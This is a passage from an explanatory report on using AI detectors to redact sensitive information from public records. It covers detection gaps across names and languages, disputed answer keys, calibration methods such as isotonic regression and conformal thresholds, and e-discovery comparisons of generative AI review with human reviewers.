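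The passages were deliberately ambiguous, and untrained people classified only about two-thirds of a sample of the hardest names correctly. Some of the misses were therefore due to a lack of context. But adding a hint and one worked example to the instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall from 78% to 95%, so much of the problem was that the model failed to recognize names even when it had enough context. An office that doesn't know which names its model misses should expect a smaller gain, because the example closely resembled the test passages.

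The experiment shows that people with unusual names can get less protection. It doesn't measure differences between ethnic groups, because it groups names by what they resemble. Pham and colleagues cite earlier research that found demographic bias in name-recognition tools that don't use large language models. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (2025) also reports that many name detectors may protect demographic groups unequally, partly because their training data lacks diversity. An office that tested its detector only on popular American names would miss this problem.

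Detectors also miss more in some languages than in others. Hsu and Berlin measured how often detectors found card, Social Security and tax numbers in invented texts in eight languages. An NVIDIA GLiNER model found 66% of them in English and 41% in Hindi. Cisco's own detector found all of them in English but only 65% in Hindi. If the housing office used either detector on tenants' letters, it would probably expose Hindi speakers more often than English speakers.

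Local training examples can help. According to Hsu and Berlin, Uppala found that an older token-labelling model outperformed the untrained Privacy Filter after being trained on 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, depending on the type of text.

### Sensitive facts that aren't identifiers

*RedacBench*, from Jeon and colleagues, also covers clues such as "who lives above the boiler room". Each test gives a model a text and a written policy, for example that instructors' names are confidential. The model must remove whatever violates the policy and leave the rest.

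Jeon and colleagues tried three methods on 11 models: masking words that match the policy, rewriting the text to hide the sensitive facts, and rewriting the result again. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged which facts a reader could still infer. Its error rates in two checks were 1.45% and 2.62%, too low to explain the large differences between methods. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini.

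| Method | Sensitive propositions removed | Other propositions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 41.8% | 75.8% |
| Rewriting once | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Rewriting twice | 80.9% | 37.6% |

The last row is the most protective result in the test. It still let readers infer almost a fifth of the sensitive propositions, and it removed more than 60% of the information they were entitled to see. With the same method, GPT-5 removed fewer of the sensitive propositions (77.1%) but kept more of the others (45.6%).

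An agency answering a FOIA request deletes parts of a record without rewriting the rest, so the masking results are the most relevant to it. Across the 11 models, masking removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive propositions and kept 73% to 85% of the others. Jeon and colleagues suggest that masking may have reached its limit, since changing the model made little difference. But their masking matched keywords, and a system that deleted whole clauses could remove more of the sensitive facts without rewriting anything.

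### When the text doesn't settle what a string is

A detector is tested against an answer key, and the people who write the key have to label the same ambiguous text. AI4Privacy, a widely used collection of invented texts, contains the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" Its labels mark the string as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence indicates a passport.

Hsu and Berlin wrote detailed definitions of 12 kinds of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini relabel the collection. Under their definitions, a string with no distinctive format counts only if the text makes clear what it is. The two sets of labels disagreed widely on card, driver's licence, passport, Social Security and tax numbers. In each category, between 59% and 86% of the examples marked in at least one set were marked only in the original labels.

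Most of these examples contained few clues for the reader. A word naming the category, such as "passport", appeared in 0.24% of them, compared with 54.2% of the examples marked in both sets.

Hsu and Berlin then measured recall at a fixed false positive rate. They adjusted each detector's threshold until it wrongly reported a given kind of identifier in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. This makes the comparison fairer, since any detector can raise its recall by flagging more text. The table shows some of the results on AI4Privacy.

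| Identifier and detector | Recall with Cisco's labels | Recall with the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security number, Cisco | 92.3% | 23.7% |
| Social Security number, NVIDIA GLiNER | 49.4% | 12.6% |
| Passport number, Cisco | 96.7% | 74.0% |
| Passport number, Fastino GLiNER2 | 82.5% | 19.7% |
| Phone number, Cisco | 90.4% | 79.7% |
| Phone number, Privacy Filter | 94.8% | 95.3% |

The detectors' outputs and thresholds are the same in both columns. Changing the answer key alone moved the recall of Cisco's detector on Social Security numbers by 69 percentage points. A buyer who sees only a recall figure therefore can't tell whether the detector is good or the labels are easy.

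Cisco's labels aren't clearly the right ones. When Hsu and Berlin had two other language models judge a sample of the disagreements in these five categories, the models chose Cisco's labels 68% and 72% of the time. Cisco also trained its detector on labels of this kind, which gives the detector an advantage in the first column. Across two collections, the detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons when scored against Cisco's labels and in 9 of 14 when scored against the original ones.

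Neither way of labelling YV9022888 is satisfactory for redaction. A detector trained on the original labels learns to give confident scores without evidence, while one trained on Cisco's labels learns to ignore a string that could well be someone's passport number. An office that wants to send such strings to a reviewer needs a label for "can't tell from this text", so that the detector can learn to give them a middling score.

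A detector can also learn to miss things from the labels it is trained on. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-PII dataset, the original labels generally didn't mark an IP address (a number that identifies a device on a network) if it was part of a web address. NVIDIA's GLiNER model, trained on that dataset, found 99.5% of the IP addresses marked in the original labels but only 72.1% of those marked in Cisco's. Hsu and Berlin think the model learned this omission from the original labels.

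The 0.1% limit suits a company that scans huge volumes of ordinary messages. An office that considers a leaked Social Security number 500 times as harmful as an over-redaction should accept many more false alarms, which could give it higher recall from the same detectors.

### When people disagree about what to withhold

People redacted 47.7% of the contextual entities in the *RedactionBench* study. The benchmark accepts either choice for contextual text, so this figure isn't an error rate. Everyone may have been guessing, or people may have agreed on which entities to redact.

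Brynjólfsson and colleagues found that two people looking at the same contextual entity disagreed about whether to redact it 33% of the time, compared with 18% for mandatory entities and 10% for safe text. If each decision about a contextual entity had been a coin toss, they would have disagreed half the time. Some participants redacted nearly every contextual entity and others hardly any, which suggests that they had different general attitudes to privacy.

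Part of this disagreement could come from missing information, because the benchmark presents each document in isolation. The participants also weren't specialists. Baron and colleagues provide better evidence that informed people disagree. Two lawyers with FOIA expertise separately marked 447 paragraphs from Clinton White House files for the deliberative process privilege, and they disagreed on 75. The same lawyer wanted to withhold the paragraph in 69 of those cases.

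Many of the disputed paragraphs came from talking points for officials' public appearances. In 2018, the federal district court in Washington had issued two conflicting decisions on whether the privilege covers such documents. After discussion, the lawyers agreed on every paragraph and chose to withhold 62 of the 75. A model trained on their agreed labels would learn that compromise, but the law would still be unsettled.

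### Finding deliberative text

Baron and colleagues trained several simple classifiers on the lawyers' markings. The best classifiers reached an F1 of 70% to 83% when they were trained and tested on the same reviewer's markings. The highest figure came from a batch in which about half the paragraphs were privileged, and marking every paragraph in that batch as privileged would have given an F1 of 67%. Differences between reviewers, and between the officials whose files they read, made the task harder.

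A keyword search did much worse. In the files of Elena Kagan, then a White House lawyer, searching for words such as "proposal" and "recommendation" found 32% of the privileged paragraphs.

Larooij and Graus took their 4,502 sentences from the same White House files and used another team's labels for each sentence. They compared two language models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with that team's results for BERT, a smaller model trained on labelled sentences. Qwen is small enough to run on an agency's own computer, which matters because agencies often can't send unreviewed records to an outside company. Gemini is a commercial model that runs on Google's servers.

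| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, simple question | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning steps and examples | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, up to three rounds of voting | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple question | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The reasoning steps had Qwen check whether the sentence came before a final decision and whether it expressed an opinion. The examples were sentences it had previously misclassified. Together, the steps and examples raised recall from 0.46 to 0.80, but they also made Qwen flag far more harmless sentences. On the full collection, BERT still had a higher F1 than this small language model.

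Qwen output only 0 or 1, so its users had no threshold to adjust. Rewording the instruction also changed which sentences Qwen flagged, but much less predictably than adjusting a threshold would. An office could lower BERT's threshold slightly to catch a few more privileged sentences, but it can't know in advance how adding a line to Qwen's instruction will change what Qwen flags.

Qwen did better than BERT on the batch that was hardest for earlier models, finding 75% of the deliberative sentences to BERT's 57%, with roughly similar precision. The comparison on the full collection may also overstate BERT's relative performance, because BERT was trained on other sentences from the same files.

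Having the model check its own work made leaks more common. In the voting setup, the model answered once, then answered again after seeing its first answer, and a third answer settled any disagreement. Recall fell from 0.46 to 0.40. In another setup, Qwen worked through the reasoning steps, then criticised its own reasoning, and a final judgement settled any disagreement. Recall fell from 0.75 with the reasoning steps alone to 0.48. Larooij and Graus looked at 1,538 cases in which the final judgement overturned the first answer. The changes correctly cleared 611 harmless sentences, but wrongly cleared 476 deliberative ones and caught only 129 deliberative sentences that the first answer had missed. Another round with the same model is therefore a poor substitute for a human reviewer.

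The models seem to rely heavily on phrasing. Among the deliberative sentences that Qwen classified correctly in every setup, 85% contained a first-person word such as "I" or "we", and 75% contained a verb such as "could" or "should". The figures for the easy non-deliberative sentences were 35% and 17%. Relying on such words works well for "I think the draft inspection policy goes too easy on landlords", but would work less well for a recommendation phrased as an instruction.

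These experiments also test only part of the legal decision. The 4,502 sentences were labeled without regard to the rest of the document, and Baron and colleagues left out the foreseeable harm test. A detector built this way would probably flag the official's opinion in the boiler email, but it would not have been trained to judge whether releasing that opinion would harm the office's future discussions, which the office must consider before withholding it.

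## Turning a model's score into a probability that can be trusted

The cost rules treat a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance that the span is sensitive. That is accurate only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the observed frequencies, so about 30% of the spans it scores 0.3 turn out to be sensitive. Detectors often aren't calibrated, so an office has to compare their scores with people's decisions and correct the scores.

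Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking. If 2% of an archive's spans are sensitive, a detector that scores every span 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which spans are sensitive. Another detector might rank every sensitive span above every harmless one but give them all scores that are far too high. Correcting the scores fixes the second detector but not the first. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for spotting false statements by chatbots, one method produced well-calibrated probabilities but ranked true and false statements hardly better than chance.

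### Comparing scores with what people found

In this invented example, the housing office's staff label 10,000 candidate spans from past requests and find that 200 are sensitive. They then group the spans by the model's score and count the sensitive ones in each group.

| Detector's score | Spans | Sensitive | Observed frequency | After logistic scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
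| 0.001 | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.003 | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 300 | 18 | 6% | 4% | 5.5% |
| 0.10 | 300 | 15 | 5% | 6% | 5.5% |
| 0.30 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 14% | 15% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 117 | 58.5% | 60% | 58.5% |

With the earlier costs (50 for a leak, 1 for an over-redaction and 0.2 for a review), the system should ask a reviewer when the probability that a span is sensitive is between 0.4% and 80%. If it treated the raw scores as probabilities, it would release all 1,000 spans in the second row and leak 12 of them, at a cost of 600, whereas reviewing them all would cost 200. It would also redact all 200 spans in the last row, although 83 are harmless. The phone number in the boiler email scored 0.3 but is about 15% likely to be sensitive, which is still within the range where the system should ask.

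Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, corrects the scores with a smooth curve:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × z + b)), where z = ln(score / (1 − score))

Software chooses the a and b that best fit the labels. Here a is about 0.72 and b is about −1.17. A simpler version, temperature scaling, adjusts only a and leaves b at zero.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Where the labels break that rule, it merges the neighbouring groups. Spans scored 0.10 were sensitive slightly less often than those scored 0.05, so it gives both groups their combined frequency, 33 out of 600.

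Logistic scaling needs fewer labels because it estimates only two numbers, but its curve can fit badly in places. For example, it puts the second row at 0.5%, less than half the observed frequency. Isotonic regression follows the labels more closely, including any chance variation in them. The office should check either correction on documents it didn't use to fit the curve. If a tool offers only fixed cut-offs, staff can still measure what share of the spans on each side of a cut-off are sensitive.

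*RadAnnotate* (2026) used isotonic regression to correct a language model's confidence in its labels for radiology reports. At one setting, the system automatically accepted 20% fewer reports after the correction, and the accepted reports' average match with the correct labels rose from 0.865 to 0.890. The best confidence threshold varied by category, and no threshold gave acceptable results for findings that the radiologist had described as uncertain.

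Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and observed frequency, weighted by the number of spans. In the table it is only 0.012, even though the detector is badly wrong about the spans it scores 0.90, because the 8,000 spans in the first row dominate the average. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) reports that the usual measures also work poorly in text classification when most labels are rare. An office should look at the frequencies near its own thresholds instead of relying on one average.

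### Why low scores are the hardest to check

Very few of the spans that score near the limit for release are sensitive. The first row of the table contains 8,000 labels but only eight sensitive spans.

To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.4% of a group of spans are sensitive, the office would have to label about 750 of them and find none sensitive. If it found one, it would need about 1,190 labels in total. For Social Security numbers, where the limit is 0.04%, it would need about 7,500 labels even if it found none.

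Those figures assume that each label is a separate piece of evidence, which is rarely true within a document. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), a tool for removing identifiers from clinical notes, gives the example of a hospital acronym that the model can't read and that appears several times in one note. Its evaluation therefore estimates uncertainty by document rather than by span. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) keeps all of a patient's notes together, because they share names and dates. The housing office should similarly count a long email thread as one piece of evidence.

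Labellers can also miss sensitive text. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) deals with identifiers that have meaning only inside one hospital, which both detectors and reference labels can miss. If the housing office's staff had overlooked 25 sensitive spans among the 8,000 in the first row, the true frequency would be above the 0.4% limit, and the system should have sent all 8,000 to a reviewer.

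A low score can be far below the true probability. One method in *HalluScan* gave most statements a score from 0.05 to 0.20, but between 39% and 69% of those were false. An error of that size in a redaction system would release large amounts of sensitive text.

### How reliable language models' confidence is

According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), the simple neural networks of the early 2000s usually gave well-calibrated probabilities, but a 2017 study found that newer networks did not.

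Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, tested three GLiNER models on finding names of people, organisations, places and products. The models were consistently overconfident, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.47. Temperature scaling roughly halved the error. The scores were much better for ranking spans, with a correct span scoring higher than an incorrect one 76% to 86% of the time.

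A user can get a confidence estimate from a language model that generates text by asking it for a percentage, by reading the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it wrote, or by having it answer several times and checking how often the answers agree.

In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the second and third kinds. They trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on about 1,000 sentences from company filings. The model then extracted the names of people, organisations and places from other filings, financial news and tweets. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a correct name gets higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

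| Source of confidence | Calibration error (filings / news / tweets) | Ranking (filings / news / tweets) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole answer | 0.51 / 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.63 |
| Token probabilities, name only | 0.36 / 0.41 / 0.37 | 0.80 / 0.69 / 0.72 |
| Agreement across five answers | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.69 / 0.67 / 0.68 |

Agreement was by far the best calibrated. The probability of the whole answer was misleading partly because most of the answer was fixed formatting, which the model generated with probability near 1 whether or not the name was right.

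Agreement across five answers can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so a redaction system would need hundreds of answers for each passage to separate a 0.4% risk from a 2% risk. The method also failed on news and tweets when the answers agreed most, because the model sometimes made the same mistake every time.

Models differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In a question-answering test, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. If a redaction model said it was 98% sure that a span was harmless, the office would put the risk of a leak at 2%, but the risk would be about 18% if the model was as overconfident as GPT-5.6-sol was in that test.

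*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions, found that newer models aren't always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated of the models it highlights, but was consistently underconfident. Small models do much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. An agency that keeps its records on its own computers would probably use a model of about that size. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence did, so the agency should use those probabilities if its software exposes them.

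No one kind of confidence is best in every study. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which kind appears best can depend on how researchers measure it, even when the answers are the same. Most of these tests don't involve deciding what to withhold, so they can't replace measuring a model on the office's own records.

The name-finding tests are also limited for redaction because they measure confidence only in the names a model extracted. A name the model misses has no score to correct. The final step of OpenAI's Privacy Filter omits scores even for the spans it returns, so Hsu and Berlin had to reconstruct the scores from the underlying token probabilities.

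### Setting a threshold from whole documents

An office can set a threshold without first turning scores into accurate probabilities. The method is called conformal calibration, and it limits the share of documents that contain a leak. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out the general theory in 2005. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, use a version that applies to redaction:

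1. Take a random sample of documents that contain sensitive text, say 100, and have people mark every sensitive span.
2. Run the detector and write down, for each document, the lowest score it gave to any truly sensitive span. If it scored "Maria" 0.95, the phone number 0.30 and the clause about where Maria lives 0.12, the value for that email is 0.12. Any higher threshold would leak something.
3. Sort the 100 values from lowest to highest.
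4. Choose α, the share of documents in which a leak is acceptable, and find the value at position ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where n is the number of documents and the brackets mean rounding down. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, this is 10.1 rounded down, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest value.
5. In new documents, redact every span that scores at or above the threshold.

This catches every sensitive span in at least 90% of new documents, on average. If a new document comes from the same source as the 100, its lowest score is equally likely to fall at any of the 101 positions in the combined sorted list. The document leaks only if that score is below the threshold, which happens at no more than ten of those positions, so the chance of a leak is at most 10/101, or 9.9%.

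The detector has to score everything that might be sensitive. If it never marks a sensitive span as a candidate, that span's score is effectively zero. Once ten of the 100 documents contain such a span, the tenth-lowest value is zero, and keeping the guarantee requires redacting everything.

### A test on medical notes

Huang and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, one of which was finding personal health information in medical notes. They tested detection sentence by sentence and did not mask anything. The notes averaged 23 sentences, and 13.9% of all sentences contained personal information. They set each threshold using 100 notes, tested it on the rest and averaged the results over 400 random splits. There were 637 test notes.

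In the main results, a note counted as a success if the system found at least 80% of its sensitive sentences. Because the required number rounds up, the system had to find every sensitive sentence in a note with four or fewer, and the average note had about three. In a note with ten, it could miss two.

The success rate was within one percentage point of the target on all seven tasks. The table shows how much of the medical text the system left unflagged under two scoring methods. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed a detailed written prompt. In the second, the same model scored each sentence four times with different labelled examples, and the system averaged the scores.

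| Target share of notes | Sentences left unflagged, written prompt | Sentences left unflagged, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15% | 62% |
| 90% | 43% | 72% |
| 80% | 72% | 82% |

At the same 90% target success rate, the written prompt flagged 57% of the text and the averaged scores flagged 28%. Even 28% is about twice the share of sentences that were sensitive. The guarantee controls leaks, and only a better detector reduces over-redaction at the same target.

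The examples didn't fully replace a description of the task. When the researchers removed a one-line hint, a measure of how well the averaged scores ranked sensitive sentences fell from 0.88 to 0.55. Results on most of the other tasks hardly changed. Huang and colleagues explain that regulation defines what counts as personal health information, so the model couldn't infer the definition from a few examples. FOIA exemptions are also legal definitions, so an office should probably give the model the rule as well as examples.

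### What the guarantee leaves out

If the office released 10,000 documents containing sensitive text under a 90% guarantee, about 1,000 of them could still include a leak. Under this guarantee, a document that leaks one first name also counts the same as one that leaks 50 Social Security numbers.

A stricter guarantee needs many more labels. For α = 0.001, or one document in 1,000, the office would need at least 999 labelled documents, because with fewer, the position in step 4 rounds down to zero. With exactly 999, the threshold would be the lowest value in the set, so one unusual document or one labelling mistake could determine it.

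The 90% is also an average over all the samples of 100 documents that the office might have drawn. The true share of documents without a leak depends on the sample, and for nine samples in ten it would be between about 85% and 94%.

The guarantee doesn't limit how much harmless text the system redacts. If the tenth-lowest value is 0.05, the system would redact the 1,000 spans in the housing office's table that score 0.05 or more, and 820 of them are harmless. A detector that scored text at random could meet the same guarantee by redacting nearly everything.

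An average can also hide very poor results for one group of documents. If five of the 100 labelled documents were letters in Hindi, the system could leak something from all five and still meet its target. Singh and colleagues found an extreme example in data on fraud, disease and equipment failure, where common harmless cases and rare serious ones shared a threshold. Some models met their overall target while covering less than 1% of the serious cases. Separate thresholds raised coverage of those cases by an average of 61.7 percentage points. The redaction method uses only scores from truly sensitive spans, so harmless text can't mask failures on sensitive text in this way, but the method can still fail for a rare language, agency or type of identifier.

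Separate thresholds also have a drawback. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) applied conformal methods to software that checks passport photos against 14 criteria. A shared threshold covered 90% of cases overall but only 37% of the violations of one criterion. With separate thresholds for compliant photos and violations, average coverage of violations was between 89% and 92% on every criterion. When the guarantee had to hold for all 14 criteria at once, however, the system asked people to retake nearly every photo.

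To keep a redaction system's leaks of five types of identifier below 10% of documents in total, an office could allow 2% for each type. It would then need at least 49 labelled documents containing each type, and the system would black out more harmless text because its thresholds would be lower.

### When the author, agency or document type changes

Both score correction and conformal calibration assume that new documents resemble the labelled ones. Zheng and colleagues show how confidence can become less useful when they don't. On company filings, 34.3% of sentences contained at least one error, but fewer than 2% did among the 40% the model was most confident about. On financial news, the error rate fell from 58.8% to between about 15% and 25% when the model answered only the sentences it was most confident about. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no measure of confidence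 identified a usefully large group of correct ones.

A new kind of document can also cause over-redaction. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Microsoft's Presidio had high recall on tutoring conversations but often mistook mathematical notation for personal identifiers. The housing office could have the same problem with boiler serial numbers if it had calibrated its detector on ordinary emails.

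The detector's confidence scores may not show that a text is unfamiliar. In Chaganti's tests, average confidence was higher on documents where the model made fewer mistakes, but it was not clearly related to the share of names that were new. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest checking for a large change in the kind of text before using the scores. An office already knows the sender, agency, language and form of most records, so it can treat the scores for any new combination as uncalibrated until staff have labelled a sample.

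Sometimes only the prevalence changes. If sensitive and harmless spans look the same as before but one kind has become more common, the office can adjust the probabilities with a formula:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. The phone number had a 15% chance of being sensitive in an archive where 2% of spans were sensitive. In an archive where 10% of spans were sensitive, the same score would mean about a 49% chance. The formula doesn't work if the text itself has changed, for example because a new agency writes phone numbers in a different format.

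In that case, the office needs new labels. Staff should take a random sample of the new documents, mark all the sensitive text and compare the observed frequencies of sensitive text with the corrected probabilities. If they don't match, the office should fit the correction again, or repeat the conformal steps with at least 100 of the new documents. The office can't use only the spans reviewers have already seen, because those leave out everything the system released. Audits after release can supply some of the missing labels.

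A change to the software also requires a new check. Huang and colleagues fixed the model version and settings, but warn that the provider's servers can still produce slightly different scores between runs. A new model version could change the scores far more. In its description of Privacy Filter, OpenAI calls it a potential misuse to rely on the default settings without validating them on the user's own kind of text.

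### Setting a threshold without labels

An office with no labeled records can still choose how much text the system flags. It runs the detector on a large set of its records and lowers the threshold until the system flags, say, 3% of spans. If the office redacts all of these, it over-redacts at most 3% of the spans, but it doesn't know how many sensitive spans the system missed.

Hsu and Berlin tried this on 100,000 chatbot conversations, treating every flag as a false alarm. With false alarms limited to 0.5%, the results were close to those from labelled data. Their detector had the highest recall in 12 of 14 comparisons, rather than all 14.

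The method penalises detectors that find more true cases. Phone numbers appeared in 0.41% of the conversations. A detector that found every one would have only 0.09% left for false alarms, while a detector that missed half of them would have about 0.3%. The better detector would therefore need a higher threshold and might lose some of its advantage.

The method failed at a limit of 0.1%. This was lower than the share of conversations that contained phone numbers, so any detector that met the limit had to miss most of those conversations. Several detectors also gave their maximum score to more than 0.1% of conversations, so no threshold could make them meet the limit.

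This problem is much worse in records full of personal information. If an office had flagged at most 5% of sentences in the medical notes, where 13.9% were sensitive, it would have released most of the sensitive sentences even with a perfect detector. A flag rate is more useful for planning reviewers' workload and noticing changes. If the rate suddenly falls from 3% to 1%, the office should label a new sample before it releases more documents.

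## What legal e-discovery shows about recall, precision and human reviewers

An office that corrects a detector's scores against people's decisions needs to know how reliable those decisions are. Some of the best evidence comes from e-discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit searches its electronic records and hands over the relevant documents, which lawyers call responsive. Each side can hold back privileged documents, such as legal advice, and work product, which is material prepared for a lawsuit.

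Most e-discovery studies measure relevance review, but privilege review is the closer parallel to redaction because a miss discloses something.

| | Relevance review | Privilege review |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers look for | Documents to hand over | Documents to withhold |
| Result of a miss | The opponent never sees the evidence | The opponent sees a protected document |
| Result of a false alarm | The opponent gets an irrelevant document | The opponent loses a document it should have received |

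The relevance studies are still useful for redaction because they show how consistently people apply a legal test and how well they know their own error rates.

### Early tests of search and machine-assisted review

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested an IBM search system on about 40,000 documents from the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals ran keyword searches to answer them. The paralegals kept revising each search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

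Blair and Maron then took random samples from parts of the collection that the searches had missed but that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing they came from the samples. Across the 40 requests used for the results, precision averaged 79% but recall averaged only 20%. True recall may have been lower, because the samples didn't cover everything the searches had missed.

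The lawyers saw only the documents that the searches retrieved, and about four in five of those were relevant, so the results looked good. But a keyword search misses relevant documents that use words the searcher didn't think of. When the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, their average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

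*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that checking only the documents a search selected gives no useful upper limit on how many relevant ones it missed. Likewise, a redaction office can't estimate its leaks by checking only the text it blacked out.

In technology-assisted review, a later method, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses those decisions to rank or classify the rest. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack argued in a 2011 article that this can be more effective and efficient than having people read every document. They relied on the 2009 Legal Track, an e-discovery test within TREC, a long-running series of search technology evaluations.

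The 2009 collection contained 569,034 emails, and between 0.3% and 1.5% of them were relevant to each request. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports results ranging from 67.3% precision with 86.5% recall to 88.4% precision with 69.2% recall. Even with these results, between 13% and 31% of the relevant emails were not found.

### A generative AI tool against a team of 24

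In June 2026 the US law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two ways to review 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was relevant only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so mentioning opioid sales wasn't enough.

One workflow used aiR for Review, a generative AI tool from the e-discovery company Relativity. A lawyer wrote instructions for the tool, which then labelled every document. The other workflow was a managed review, in which 24 people read documents in an order that Relativity's active learning software kept updating as they made decisions.

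An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and found 73 relevant. The table uses the expert's decisions as the answer key. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the document counts follow from the percentages.

| | Generative tool | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
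| Relevant documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Irrelevant documents selected | 160 | 73 |
| Share of rejected documents that were relevant | 1% | 3% |
| Human working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

In the sample, the tool found 17 more relevant documents than the managed review but also selected 87 more irrelevant ones, or about five for each extra relevant document. In *Results Are In*, on Relativity's website, Keeling, one of the study's authors, argues that this tradeoff is often worthwhile in high-stakes cases.

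Elusion, the lawyers' term for the share of rejected documents that were relevant, can make a poor review look good. The managed review had an elusion rate of 3% but missed more than a third of the relevant documents. The rate was low mainly because only 7.3% of all the documents were relevant.

The managed team had also checked its work by sampling documents it had set aside. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, a critique by an analyst at the trade publication Legal IT Insider, this check put recall at 100%. If a reviewer wrongly rejected a relevant document, the document was left out of the production and the decision was used to train the software, but the check could not detect the error. Unlike Blair and Maron's lawyers, who had trusted their impressions, this team used a standard statistical check and still greatly overestimated its recall.

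An opponent may find it hard to expose such a mistake. *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), a note on *Schulte v. LinkedIn* by the law firm WilmerHale, concludes that courts will treat generative AI review as a new form of technology-assisted review. It also says that courts are reluctant to let one side investigate the other's search process without evidence of a specific problem.

WilmerHale expects courts to let parties narrow a collection with suitable search terms before they run the AI tool. A recall figure for the tool alone would not count any relevant documents that the search terms had already excluded. If the search terms kept 80% of the relevant documents and the tool found 88% of those, the whole process would have a recall of about 70%.

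### What changes when both methods do the same task

Cormack and Grossman obtained the Redgrave data and published a reanalysis in October 2026. They argue that the two headline recall figures aren't comparable. In the managed review, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a contract lawyer also marked it relevant, while the generative tool's selections counted without a lawyer's review.

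The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. Any method that needed their approval would therefore have had a recall of at most 66%, however good its software. Cormack and Grossman compared the recall of both tools under each rule:

| Which documents the party hands over | Generative tool | Active learning software |
|---|---|---|
| Those the software selects and a contract lawyer approves | 59.5% | 64% |
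| Everything the software selects | 88% | 97.2% |

The last figure overstates how well the active learning software performed. The software selected 34,409 documents for review, or 76% of the collection, so handing over everything it selected would have given a precision of only about 9%. Cormack and Grossman accept that using it this way would probably cost too much.

Their stronger evidence comes from S-CAL, a method they published in 2016. They trained it on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, and its recall roughly matched the generative tool's when both selected the same number of documents. Preparing the documents took less than an hour, and S-CAL then ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware. An office that already has a few thousand reliable decisions should therefore test a simple classifier before paying for a generative tool.

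The reanalysis also changes how well the human reviewers appear to have performed. Keeling and Grossman had disagreed before about the value of human review. *Humans Against the Machines*, by Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, defended their 2020 article, which argued that attorney review significantly improves what a party hands over. In the Redgrave data, the contract lawyers removed many irrelevant documents, raising precision from about 9% to 39%, but they also removed relevant ones, reducing recall from 97% to 64%.

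This matters for redaction because reviewers there can also overrule the software when it is right. If they rejected a third of the correct redactions a system proposed, they would leak the information those redactions covered.

The two sides also disagree about why precision was low. Keeling attributes it partly to the rarity of relevant documents, which does lower precision, all else being equal. But relevant emails were much rarer in the 2009 test, where precision was at least 67%. The difficult legal test in the Redgrave study, and disagreement about how to apply it, probably explain much of the difference.

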